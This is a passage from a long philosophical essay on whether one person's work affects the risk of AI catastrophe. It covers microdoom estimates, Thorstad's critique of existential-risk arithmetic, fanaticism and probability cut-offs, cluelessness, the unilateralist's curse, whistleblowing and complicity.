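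Replacing 0.75% with 25% in the same chain gives 0.6 microdooms, 33 times as much. Other forecasts that Hazem cites are below 25%. In a forecasting tournament published in 2023, people with a strong general record at prediction put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while specialists in the subject put it at 3%. Those figures give about 0.01 and 0.07 microdooms respectively. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate was 5%, which gives 0.12 microdooms.

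The other inputs have even less evidence behind them. The 5% reduction in risk per doubling of research comes from the low end of a range that a reader suggested in a comment on Taylor's calculation, and Hazem says nobody has measured it. Using a fixed percentage also makes one person's effect proportional to the baseline risk, which may not be true. If the risk is high because the technical problem is close to impossible, another doubling of research might remove much less than 5% of it.

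Hazem calls the 30% a judgement call. The supporting evidence is that applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, grow 1.8-fold each year, while the number of people who end up working as researchers grows only 1.25-fold. But this may point the other way, because each person is easier to replace when more people compete for a limited number of places.

*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* shows how widely one person's guesses can vary. In its low case, there is a 1% chance that 10,000 researchers lower the risk by one percentage point, or 0.01 microdooms per researcher. In its middle case, there is a 50% chance that 2,500 researchers lower it by five points, or 10 microdooms per researcher. The two estimates differ by a factor of a thousand before any adjustment for replaceability or diminishing returns.

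### Why the answers differ so much

The mean of the skewed model is more than 15,000 times Hazem's original result. Changing one assumption at a time is enough to get from one figure to the other.

| Assumption | Microdooms averted by one person |
|---|---|
| Ten percentage points divided among 350 people | 286 |
| One extra person under the logarithmic model | 49 |
| The field has 1,100 people instead of 350 | 16 |
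| The person supplies 1.7 of 15,000 researcher-years instead of being one worker among 1,100 | 2 |
| Others would have done 70% of the work anyway | 0.6 |
| A doubling removes 5% of a 25% risk instead of 1.2 percentage points | 0.6 |
| The risk is 0.75% instead of 25% | 0.02 |

The change in baseline risk is by far the largest step, and it came from a citation error. The other steps each reduce the answer by a factor of three to eight, except the change in how to describe a doubling. That one makes almost no difference, because 5% of 25% is 1.25 percentage points and the logarithmic model already implied 1.2. This agreement isn't evidence for either number, since both began as guesses. But it does mean that, once we correct the forecast, the 2023 and 2026 models differ mainly in their assumptions about the person: how much research they would do, how large the field around them is, and whether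 someone else would do the same work.

People can learn something about those inputs in their own case. Suppose a researcher contributes ten years of average-quality work that nobody else would have done. With a 25% risk and 5% per doubling, Hazem's formula gives 12 microdooms, about twenty times the corrected figure for the student. The student and the researcher can therefore agree on everything about AI and still reasonably make different choices.

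But no plausible change in the personal inputs can make up for safety research that does no good. If doubling research removes 0.005% of the risk instead of 5%, every estimate built on that input falls by a factor of a thousand. The effect of doubling research is the most important input in these models, and it has the least evidence behind it.

### When the work raises the risk

All these calculations assume that safety research makes a catastrophe less likely. *When is AI safety research harmful* explains how it could do the opposite. Research that gets AI systems to do what people want also makes them more useful, so companies are more likely to release them. If safety is very hard to achieve, some of the systems that seem safe enough to release will be unsafe. The danger is smaller if failures start small and grow gradually, because people can then learn from them. The post also argues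 that highly theoretical research adds more to the total than experiments do, because others are less likely to do it anyway.

In a comment on Hazem's post, Michael Dickens said he thought much past safety research had been harmful because it made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for more than two decades, thought even worthless research does harm by taking attention away from better work. He considered it hard to make the overall effect of research positive.

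Research could also increase the risk. If the student's 1.7 years of work raised a 25% risk by as much as Hazem's formula says they would lower it, they would add 0.6 microdooms. Hazem suggested assuming perhaps a 90% chance that safety research helps and a 10% chance that it does equal harm. The expected benefit is then 80% of the original, or about 0.5 microdooms. If the chances are 60% and 40%, the expected benefit is a fifth of the original. If the possible harm is twice as large as the possible benefit, someone who is two-thirds sure of helping has an expected effect of zero.

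The same method can roughly estimate the effect of someone who builds dangerous systems. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10,000 people develop the most powerful AI models, and each doubling of that workforce raises the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. One more developer adds 1.4 microdooms, or 0.4 if others would have done 70% of that developer's work anyway. If the same danger depended instead on a project that only 100 people had the skills to carry out, one more of them would add 144 microdooms, or 43 after the same allowance for replacement. The harm one developer does therefore depends heavily on how rare their skills are, and being one of thousands is a better excuse for a junior programmer than for one of the few people who can do the crucial step.

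Suppose one of the 10,000 leaves to join a safety field of 1,100 people, where doubling the field lowers the risk by one percentage point. Leaving averts 0.4 microdooms and joining averts 3.9, again assuming that others would have done 70% of the work in each job. Most of the benefit comes from the new job because the safety field is much smaller. Someone who resigned and did nothing else about the risk would avert about a tenth as many microdooms.

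### What one microdoom is worth

About eight billion people are alive today, so averting one microdoom saves 8,000 lives in expectation if the catastrophe would kill everyone. The student would save about 150 people on Hazem's original inputs, which give 0.02 microdooms, and nearly 5,000 with the corrected forecast. In the logarithmic model, one more worker in a field of 1,100 would save about 126,000.

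Hazem estimates that the best global health charities can save a life for $3,000 to $5,500, so saving 150 people would cost $450,000 to $825,000. A very high earner who gave $125,000 to $230,000 a year for 3.6 years could therefore do as much for people alive today as the student would on the most sceptical inputs. If the estimate is 5,000 lives, hardly anyone could match the research through donations.

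The numbers become much larger if future people count as well. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom imagined one billion people living on Earth for another billion years, which makes 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. One microdoom would then be worth ten billion lives, more than the present population. Bostrom called the scenario conservative because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers.

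Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that calculations of this kind exaggerate the stakes. Saving the ten billion lives would require lowering the chance that a catastrophe ever happens during the next billion years. A safety researcher, at best, lowers the risk in the near future, and humanity then has to survive ten million centuries, most of them with no help from anyone alive today. For a one-in-a-million chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to stay at about 1.4 in a million per century. Many advocates of work on existential risk put this century's risk at 15% to 20%. A small reduction in total risk can therefore require an enormous reduction in the risk for every century to come.

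He also criticises calculations that treat one danger as if it were the only one. His example is a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of what the world would gain by spending $250 billion to cut the risk from biological disasters by 1%. In the most favourable of their three models, a year of human life cost between 13 cents and $5. They assumed that the world would otherwise have a population of ten billion for another million years. Thorstad recalculated with a 20% risk per century from all causes, and assumed that the money lowers biological risk only in the present century. This raises the cost to between $250 and $1,000 per year of life. He puts the cost for the best global health programmes at around $100.

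Thorstad's remaining objection is that a planet that could support ten billion people for millions of years won't necessarily have that many. Birth rates have fallen below replacement level in most rich countries, and he cites projections by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, even if no catastrophe occurs. If those projections are right, one microdoom amounts to only 20,000 to 30,000 expected future lives.

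The effect of continuing risk is easy to derive. Suppose the chance of extinction is r in every century, and count a century only if humanity survives to the end of it. The expected number of centuries still to come is

(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r)/r

At a 20% risk this is four. Now suppose someone lowers the risk in this century alone by a small amount d. Humanity gains an extra chance d of surviving the century. If it does, it gets this century plus the four it can expect afterwards, which makes five. In general,

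gain = d × [1 + (1 − r)/r] = d/r

If d is one in a million and r is 20%, the gain is 5 millionths of a century, or 50,000 lives at 10 billion lives per century. With Bostrom's population of one billion, the gain would be 5,000 lives.

| Assumption about the future | Lives gained by averting one microdoom this century |
|---|---|
| Only people alive today count | 8,000 |
| 20 to 30 billion more births and no later catastrophe | 20,000 to 30,000 |
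| 10 billion lives per century, 20% risk in each | 50,000 |
| 10 billion lives per century, 1% risk in each | 1 million |
| 10 billion lives per century, 0.1% risk in each | 10 million |
| One billion people for a billion years | 10 billion |

Thorstad points out that a very high existential risk, which people often cite as a reason to work on reducing it, can make that work less valuable. If the risk stays high, surviving this century adds little, because humanity faces the same danger in the next. At a constant risk of 50% per century, averting one microdoom is worth only 20,000 lives. Pessimists about the long run therefore have less reason to value a small reduction in risk now, unless they expect the danger to pass.

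### Replies to Thorstad

The main reply is that the risk might well fall almost to zero and stay there. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that we should give this possibility at least some credence. Advanced AI might remove the other dangers, for example, or people might spread across so many star systems that no single disaster could reach them all. The post supposes that there is a 10% chance that such safety is possible, and a 10% chance that nothing else kills everyone before we reach it. The value of preventing a catastrophe now then falls by a factor of 100, which reduces Bostrom's figure to 100 million lives per microdoom. This is still 2,000 times the value at a constant 20% risk.

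This reply is strong because it works even with much smaller probabilities. Ten billion lives multiplied by 1 in 200,000 is 50,000. Anyone who thinks preventing a catastrophe this century has more than a 1-in-200,000 chance of leading to Bostrom's long, safe future should expect more than half the benefit to come from that possibility. A constant 20% risk would make such a future practically impossible, but nobody can be certain the risk is constant.

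Thorstad anticipates the argument. He calls the idea that risk is high now but will soon drop permanently the Time of Perils hypothesis, and says that people who believe present risk is high need it to claim that reducing the risk has astronomical value. He thinks there are good reasons to doubt the hypothesis, because the risk would have to fall by many orders of magnitude and every later generation would have to keep it that low, including generations that nobody alive today can monitor or punish. But to bring the estimate back down to 50,000 lives, he would need to show that the hypothesis has a tiny probability, and he doesn't attempt this in his paper.

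One reader objected that the reply changes the case for reducing risk. Originally, people only had to accept that a technology was dangerous and that the future might contain a lot of people. Now they also have to accept that the same technology, used well, could eliminate nearly every other danger. That will not persuade someone who doubts that AI could become so powerful, but many safety researchers think that well-designed AI could protect humanity for a very long time. If they are right, their work would lower the risk in later centuries too, and Thorstad's assumption that we can only affect this century's risk would be wrong in the case they care about.

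*Contra Thorstad* treats population the same way. Even if there is only a 1% chance that people will choose to fill the available space, the expected number of future lives falls by a factor of 100. The post adds that a civilisation running huge numbers of happy digital minds might create immense value in only 10,000 years. Thorstad agrees that digital minds could matter a great deal here, because their makers might program them to want to multiply.

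Another reader replied that large rewards usually become less likely as they get larger, and saw no reason why astronomical ones should be an exception. The post calls it implausible that the probability would fall just fast enough to cancel the increase in value. It also argues that the expected value of survival is infinite, because there is some chance of creating infinitely many happy minds. But one commenter pointed out that, by this reasoning, every option that leaves open a tiny chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected value. Staying in bed would then have infinite expected value too, and nobody could use the calculation to choose a career.

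## Reasoning with tiny chances and unknown direction

Very large finite rewards cause much the same problems as infinite ones. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen describes a version of Pascal's mugging in which a stranger promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days in return for your wallet. If you think there is one chance in a quadrillion that the stranger can do it, the offer is worth a thousand happy days in expectation. Being more sceptical doesn't help, because if you cut your estimate by a factor of a million, the stranger can just as easily promise a million times as many days.

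Someone told to change careers for a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction may suspect a similar trick. They may also doubt that anyone can tell whether the new career would prevent extinction or hasten it.

### Fanaticism

Philosophers call accepting the mugger's kind of trade without limit "fanaticism". Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, defines a fanatic as someone who holds that, for any probability above zero and any sure benefit, some prize is big enough to make that chance of winning it better than the sure benefit. In his main example, $2,000 can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research into running minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research might have one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of succeeding, but success would allow infinitely many happy lives. Wilkinson shares the intuition that the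 money should go to malaria, but he defends fanaticism because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

One of Wilkinson's arguments goes in small steps. Saving ten billion people with a probability of 99.9999% seems better than saving one person for certain. Multiplying the probability by 99.9999% again, in exchange for saving vastly more people, seems better still. After about 14 million such steps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million, yet every step looked like an improvement. To stop somewhere, you have to say that losing a millionth of the probability can outweigh any increase in the number saved. Wilkinson admits that some people will find this easier to accept than fanaticism.

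Another argument is about consistency. Suppose you would not give up saving one life for a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving any number of lives. You might still give up a smaller benefit, such as sparing someone a broken arm, for such a chance. But if you multiply both sides by the number of broken arms that are as bad as one death, your preference switches even though both options have grown in the same proportion. If you wouldn't give up even the slightest benefit, then somewhere between one in a trillion and certainty there must be two almost identical probabilities such that no prize at the lower one, however enormous, is better than the slightest benefit at the higher one.

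Wilkinson argues that uncertainty about events nobody can change can make a small chance of an enormous benefit better than a sure but smaller one. The total value of the world includes everything that happened in ancient Egypt, and nobody knows exactly how good or bad that was. The sure benefit lifts the total above a given level only if everything else falls just short of that level. The gamble does so if it pays off and everything else falls short by no more than the size of the prize. If we are uncertain enough about everything else, its value is very unlikely to lie in the narrow band where the sure benefit would matter. The gamble can then have the better chance of exceeding every level, which makes it better even for people who reject maximising expected value.

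So someone who would refuse the gamble if they knew all about ancient Egypt may have to accept it because they don't. Wilkinson gives a further example, the Indus Valley civilisation, about which we know even less. You know in advance that if you spent years finding out how good life was there, you would refuse the gamble whatever you learned. But you have to accept it until you have done that research.

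In practice, people are very uncertain about the rest of the universe. Wilkinson reports an argument by the philosopher Christian Tarsney that uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets is enough to justify many gambles with a probability of at least one in a billion. A one-in-a-million chance of averting a catastrophe is a thousand times larger than that.

Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory of uncertain prospects has one of three unwelcome features. Reckless theories recommend giving up any sure benefit for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a big enough gain. Timid theories permit passing up any gain, however large, to prevent a tiny increase in risk, like running out of food at home to avoid the traffic on the way to the shops. The remaining theories deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is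 better than C. According to a *Summary* of his *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney sees room for a middle position, on which people may either accept or refuse the extreme gambles. It is reasonable to take that view of positronium, but it doesn't follow that people may ignore every chance that feels small.

### Cut-offs

The obvious way to avoid fanaticism is to treat every probability below some cut-off as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton defended it in 2019 under the name Nicolausian discounting. According to Wilkinson, Monton's argument is that we only live once. Maximising expected value is a good policy for someone who faces the same gamble very many times, because the gains and losses average out, but nobody lives long enough for that to happen with one-in-a-quadrillion chances.

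Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on countless people's decisions, whose effects can average out even if no single person's do. This works better for malaria than for extinction, where everyone's efforts affect a single outcome. If 100,000 people each lower the risk of extinction by one in a million, together they lower it by ten percentage points. But that reduction is still far above any sensible cut-off for ignoring small probabilities.

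The proposed cut-offs differ enormously. According to a *Summary* of Kosonen's work, the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon based his on the chance that a 56-year-old will die on a given day, which he put at about 1 in 10,000. Monton's cut-off was about 1 in 2 quadrillion. On the corrected estimate, the career of the student in the last section would avert 0.6 microdooms, a chance well below Buffon's cut-off but about a billion times Monton's.

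Intuition is a poor guide to tiny probabilities. Wilkinson cites an experiment in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss, and another in which many thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than a riskless one. If people treat a 1% chance as zero, their feeling that a one-in-a-million chance is zero is very weak evidence that we can ignore it.

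People also act on smaller chances every day. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* cites the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who point out that driving 500 miles or cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million chance of death. Nobody calls a driver a fanatic for wearing a seat belt. The essay objects that wearing a belt takes almost no effort, so the comparison can't show that anyone should make large sacrifices for such a chance. This is correct, but how much sacrifice is justified depends on the stakes as well as the chance. If a fatal crash would take 40 years from the driver's life, a one-in-a-million chance of it is an average loss of 21 minutes, far longer than it takes to fasten a belt. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing everyone's death saves 8,000 lives on average, counting only people alive today, which can justify a much larger sacrifice.

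Driving also shows what goes wrong when people apply a cut-off to one act at a time. The chance of dying in a single mile of driving is about 1 in 500 million. Drivers who ignore any chance below 1 in 100 million would not wear a seat belt for the first mile, the second, or any other mile, even though their chance of dying in a crash over a lifetime of driving is about 1 in 100. Monton answers that people should judge repeated choices together.

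The same problem arises between people. Suppose 100,000 people could each take a precaution that lowers the risk of a catastrophe by one in a million, but all of them ignore chances below one in 100,000. None of them has a reason to act, so they leave in place ten percentage points of risk that they could have removed together. In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen (2023) argues that discounting small probabilities doesn't undermine the case for protecting the far future, partly because people should consider the probability that they make a difference together.

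One reader of *Some thoughts on fanaticism* doubted that this extension works. Drivers who talk themselves out of wearing a seat belt today will probably do so again tomorrow, so they have a reason to adopt a rule for themselves. But they have far less influence over what the rest of humanity does about extinction. The objection is fair, since nobody chooses for the whole group, but it is a better argument against the cut-off than against taking the precaution. Without a cut-off, each of the 100,000 has a reason to act whatever the others do, so no special rule about groups is needed.

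What a cut-off excludes also depends on how finely we divide up the possibilities. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) identifies this as one of the problems with ignoring improbable outcomes. Parfit's nuclear engineers could ignore a large risk of catastrophe by considering it one component at a time. Defenders of a cut-off therefore need a procedure for deciding which possibilities to group together before discarding any. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) argues that one kind of procedure brings back the fanatical verdicts.

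*Some thoughts on fanaticism* tries to repair the cut-off by grouping similar outcomes and letting the weight given to a probability fall smoothly to zero. It acknowledges that this version still fails in some contrived cases. The paper would use the cut-off to ignore a researcher who lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 10²⁰, but not to excuse people from ordinary work on existential risk, such as the AI safety spending that people actually consider, where a billion dollars might lower the risk by about 1 in 100,000.

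### Wanting to be the one who makes a difference

Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the desire to make a difference* that people who dismiss work on existential risk as too unlikely to succeed are thinking about the chance that they will personally make a difference, not the baseline risk. If they ignored only improbable outcomes, they would still have to take both survival and extinction seriously.

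The paper separates benevolence, which is wanting the world to be better, from wanting to make a difference oneself. In its simplest example, a child is drowning and there is room for only one rescuer. Abdullah is better placed to help, but Jacinta jumps in first because she wants to be the one who does good. In another example, Jon can help after a landslide. If the disaster is mild, he will save two people and one will die. If it is severe, he will save six and fourteen will die. Jon hopes it is severe. His preference does no harm, since he can't affect the severity, but it is hardly benevolent.

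The wish can do real harm once people are unsure what their acts will achieve. Suppose someone has to choose before a coin toss, and the numbers measure how good the world will be:

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 21 |

Suppose the world will end up with a value of 0 or 10, with equal probability, if a person does nothing. Action A adds 10 in either case, so the world ends up at 10 or 20. Action B adds 21 in the first case and nothing in the second, so the world ends up at 21 or 10. B is better because it has the same chance of 10 and offers 21 where A offers 20. But people who dislike the risk of having achieved nothing may choose A, even though B gives the world better prospects.

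In a related example, Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project and a risky one. A safe project saves two lives but also does a small harm, equivalent to, say, a tenth of a life. A risky project saves either four lives or none, and if both choose risky projects, exactly one will succeed, though nobody knows which. Both dislike the thought of saving nobody, so they choose the safe projects and together do 3.8 lives' worth of good, when two risky projects would have been certain to save four lives. Research on existential risk may often be like this. If only one of several approaches will work, a field in which most people's projects fail could do more good than one in which everybody insists on a modest success of their own.

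Greaves and colleagues do not claim that wanting to make a difference is always wrong. People may reasonably want their lives to be meaningful, and there is more to morality than benevolence. But if the aim is to make a catastrophe less likely, someone who could do a job fairly well should be glad if it goes to someone who would do it better.

### When the direction is unknown

Suppose a public warning about a dangerous technology has a 6-in-a-million chance of averting a catastrophe, because regulators might act on it. It also has a 4-in-a-million chance of causing one, because a rival government might start its own programme. On balance, the warning lowers the risk by 2 in a million. If the chances are instead 5 and 5, the overall risk doesn't change, and if they are 4 and 6, the warning raises it by 2 in a million.

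Estimates like these could easily be wrong by half, in which case the warning's net effect could be anywhere from 7 in a million for the better to 3 in a million for the worse. An act with a 2-in-a-million chance of helping and no chance of harm has the same expected effect as the warning, but an error of half would only change it to 1 or 3 in a million. Uncertainty about whether an act helps or harms is therefore a more serious problem than a small effect, because an act that seems helpful could be harmful on balance if the estimates are wrong.

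Uncertainty about direction also makes information more valuable. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the rival government already knows about the technology. If it does, the warning has a 10-in-a-million chance of averting a catastrophe and can do no harm. If it doesn't, the warning has the same chance of causing one and can do no good. Publishing without checking lowers the risk by 2 in a million, as before. Finding out first, and publishing only if the government already knows, lowers it by 6 in a million. Even asking an adviser who is right four times out of five, and publishing only if the adviser says the government knows, lowers it by 4 in a million, twice as much as publishing without checking.

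### Cluelessness

Some philosophers doubt that we can ever learn enough. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, a distant ancestor of Hitler. Almost anything we do slightly changes who meets whom and when they conceive children, so it changes which people exist centuries later. Lenman concluded that the effects we can foresee are a tiny part of the total and give a consequentialist very little basis for deciding what to do.

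The usual reply is that the unforeseeable effects cancel out. The bandit had no more reason to expect a tyrant to be born eventually if he spared the woman than if he killed her. He should therefore have decided based on the deaths he could foresee, those of the woman and her child. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves accepted this reply for such cases, which she called simple cluelessness. But she thought it failed in complex cases, where we have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no good way to weigh them. Saving children from malaria, for example, changes the size of later populations, and people can argue at length about whether that is good or bad. Safety research that also makes dangerous products easier to sell is another complex case, and so is the public warning.

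In complex cases, giving a single probability may imply more knowledge than anyone has. Someone might only be able to say that the warning, if it matters at all, is between 40% and 70% likely to help. If it has a 10 in a million chance of mattering, its chance of helping minus its chance of harming is then between −2 and +4 in a million. In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), Andreas Mogensen considered the rule that an option is permissible unless some other option is better on every probability in the range. Under this rule, publishing the warning and keeping quiet are both permissible. Mogensen argued that the same reasoning makes it hard to show that giving to a malaria charity is better than giving to one that grants the wishes of sick children.

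Anthony DiGiovanni goes further in his 2025 essay series, *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance*. He argues that our acts have many consequences that nobody has thought of, or that we have thought of only vaguely. We can't assume that these balance out, because we don't know what they are, and the consequences we have thought of may not be representative. If so, an impartial altruist may have to suspend judgement even about work that seems to lower existential risk.

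Cluelessness helps the fatalist less than it might seem to, because if nobody can tell whether speaking does more good than harm, nobody can tell whether silence does either. The engineer who says nothing and keeps building also affects who exists in a thousand years. Cluelessness doesn't favour more ordinary good deeds either, since, as Greaves and colleagues note, the effects of global health work on the far future are at least as unclear. A person who takes cluelessness seriously enough to stop worrying about extinction should be equally unsure whether to save a drowning child. Few people are unsure about that, and most would sooner conclude that something is wrong with the argument, or that we have reasons to act that don't depend on the total of all consequences.

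Judging whether an act makes an accident more likely is often easier than comparing the total value of two possible futures. We know, for example, that hiding a failed safety test raises the risk. If we also assume that humanity's survival is good, this gives us a reason to be honest without having to forecast the next thousand years. For some other acts, such as joining a careful company that competes in a dangerous race, it is much harder to tell whether they raise or lower the risk, even over five years.

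When people can't tell whether an act would help or harm, they can keep their options open. Publishing a dangerous discovery can't be undone, so an unsure researcher can hold it back for a month and decide later. Waiting can also be dangerous, because a warning that arrives after the launch may be useless. People can also look for acts that seem good on many different views of the future. Checking a calculation before a bomb test is a good idea whether you think disaster is likely or very unlikely, and whether or not you approve of the bomb. If DiGiovanni is right, agreement among the views we have thought of is little evidence about the ones we haven't. But an act that many views support still seems more sensible than one that only a single contested theory recommends.

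### The unilateralist's curse

A person's own estimate is especially unreliable when many people could do the same thing and only the most optimistic will do it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) begins with a hypothetical case in which scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. The details are soon widely known.

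Suppose that ten people can each release something harmful, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging that the release would do good. If p is the chance of one person's mistake and N the number of people, the chance that at least one of them releases it is

1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Everyone in the example means well and is right nine times out of ten, but the least accurate judgement decides for all of them. Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) starts from the winner's curse, a similar problem in auctions. The winner may well have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

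Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many others could have imported rabbits, and only one person had to think it was a good idea. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium might start an explosive chain reaction. He kept quiet at first, but when war broke out he told his colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the danger of a German bomb.

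The curse also applies when one person can block something good. If all ten members of a committee must approve a useful precaution, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, there is again a 65% chance that the committee blocks it.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in such situations should become less willing to act alone. They can share their evidence, keep their own opinion but act as they think a majority of those able to act would vote, or require a larger estimated benefit before acting. In one version of the model, the only person able to act should do so whenever the estimated benefit is above zero. If four people are able to act, each should do so only if their estimate exceeds zero by at least their typical error.

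Majority voting greatly reduces the chance of a mistaken release if people's errors are independent. Suppose ten people each have a 10% chance of wrongly favouring release. If any of them can act alone, the chance of a mistaken release is 65%, but if six must agree, it is about 1 in 7,000. Consultation much less formal than a vote also helps. If a release requires any two of the ten to favour it, the chance of a mistake is 26%, and if it requires three, it is 7%.

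### Deciding whether to speak

The unilateralist's curse arises only when one person can bring about the result regardless of what everyone else does. Publishing the recipe for a deadly virus fits this description. Publicly calling a laboratory careless usually doesn't, because regulators, journalists and voters still have to decide whether to believe it and what to do. Signing an open letter fits even less well. Yet *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* observes that people often invoke the curse to try to stop others from doing something that might cause harm.

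Someone who holds dangerous information should ask how many others have it and why they have kept quiet. If several of them independently considered publishing and decided against it, that is strong evidence that publication would do harm. If they never thought about it, or kept quiet for fear of losing their jobs, their silence is only weak evidence.

Deferring to the majority can also go badly wrong. Suppose ten insiders have information that the public needs, but each has only a 10% chance of seeing that disclosure would do good, because they all trust the same managers. Assume their judgements are otherwise independent. If each acts on their own judgement, there is a 65% chance that somebody speaks up. If they follow the majority, the chance that they disclose it is about 1 in 7,000.

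Bostrom and colleagues consider the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record that showed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to the documents presumably thought nobody should leak them, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. The paper suggests that the vote might have to include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted to know what the documents contained. It adds that the people able to take an action are often unrepresentative, because those who thought it a bad idea never acquired the ability. This is a clear worry at a company that builds a dangerous technology, where the people most opposed to the work never applied or have already left.

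Bostrom and colleagues also accept that their principle would make things worse where people are already too reluctant to act alone. Confidentiality agreements, loyalty and the fear of dismissal discourage employees from speaking up, so an employee who has seen evidence of danger usually needs less encouragement to conform than a scientist who is eager to publish first. The employee can often avoid the dilemma by giving the warning without the dangerous details. They can tell a regulator that a system failed its safety test without publishing instructions for exploiting the failure, and if nine colleagues have already told the regulator, a tenth report does little harm.

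## Arguments for a duty that does not depend on making a difference

A tenth report may also do little good, so the tenth colleague might reasonably ask whether they still have to make it. If only expected effects count, the answer depends on the chance that nine reports were not enough. Some philosophers have looked for duties that would hold even if that chance were zero. They have mostly written about climate change, and not all of their arguments apply to a catastrophe that can happen only once.

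Two invented cases illustrate what each argument would require. A company has offered Lena, a researcher, a job that would speed up a dangerous technology. If she turns it down, someone just as capable will probably take it. Omar understands the danger and could write to his member of parliament, but the government will act only if many thousands of people complain.

### The case against any such duty

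Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, asked what could make it wrong to drive a gas-guzzling car for fun on a Sunday. He examined the moral principles that might forbid it and concluded that none does. The drive isn't necessary for global warming, which will happen anyway, and it isn't sufficient, because nothing would happen unless a great many other people burned fuel too. He allows that it may be morally better to leave the car at home, and that people who regularly waste fuel should perhaps feel ashamed, but he denies that they have a duty to stop. He thinks their duty is to get governments to address climate change.

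Freiman (2023), in *Is It All For Nothing?*, uses a principle from Budolfson that supports the first half of this. Under this principle, nobody has to make a sacrifice if they know that it would do no significant good and that no significant duty, such as respect for someone's rights, requires it. Freiman's example is a town that will flood unless enough people help build a levee. If you know that far too few of your neighbours are helping, it seems you don't have to join them.

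Budolfson, in *Collective Action, Climate Change, and the Ethical Significance of Futility*, applies the principle to a case in which an asteroid will kill everyone unless we all gather in Kansas and fire ray guns at it together, and clearly not nearly enough people will come. He thinks you may spend your last days at home, even if each person who fires delays the end by a thousandth of a second. The version with the delay is less obvious than he suggests, because a thousandth of a second for each of eight billion people adds up to about 93 days of human life, in return for one person's unpleasant week. But it is hard to see how an extra millisecond would benefit anyone.

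Without the clause about other duties, the principle would allow someone to join in a beating whenever one more attacker would leave the victim no worse off. But the clause also means that the principle cannot show that people like Lena have no duty, since it excuses them only if we have looked for other duties and found none. The principle also covers only people who know that their effort is futile. The townspeople can find out by going to the levee and counting who is there, but Omar can't know how many letters other people will write next month.

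Freiman argues that the principle also undermines the advice to lobby governments. The chance of casting the deciding vote in an American presidential election is roughly 1 in 60 million, and a protest march would be just as effective without any one marcher. Voting well also takes work, because voters have to find out which policies would help. So if futility excuses the Sunday drive, it excuses political inaction too. Freiman takes no position on whether it excuses either of them. But Lena can't say that refusing the job is pointless and that citizens should demand regulation instead, since Omar could call his letter pointless for the same reason.

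### Taking part in a wrong

Kutz (2010), in *Complicitous Accountability*, a chapter of a book first published in 2000, discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. About 8,000 airmen took part, and on Kutz's account no single one of them made a difference to the destruction. Kutz still holds every one of them accountable, by an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. People who intentionally take part in what a group does are among those who did it.
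2. Those who did a wrong together are each accountable for it, whatever difference their own part made.
3. So anyone who intentionally takes part in a wrong is accountable for it, even if it would have happened without them.

*Complicity* means sharing responsibility for a wrong by taking part in it, whether or not one's part was needed. Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* describes how Kutz applies this idea to employees. An engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them end up in land mines. Miriam, a pacifist, works in a university lab on a technology with likely military uses, and the Defense Department pays for the research. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project, so she cannot honestly claim to intend her work without intending the project.

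Pauer-Studer objects that some people are good enough at deceiving themselves to keep the two apart. If complicity depended on what Miriam could sincerely believe about her role, the best self-deceivers would be the least guilty. Pauer-Studer would look instead at the institution's aims and rules, and ask whether an employee's account of the job is coherent given what the institution does. On this test, if the company created the post to build the technology faster, then that is what Lena would be doing there, however she describes the work to herself.

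The complicity argument applies better to Lena than to the Sunday driver. Drivers don't share a project, and none of them intends to warm the planet, whereas a company has a goal and hires people to pursue it. Also, we know that exhaust fumes warm the planet, but people disagree about whether a careful company in a dangerous race raises or lowers the risk. Kutz's argument assumes that the project is wrong, so if Lena doubts that, she needs evidence about the company before she can apply the argument to herself.

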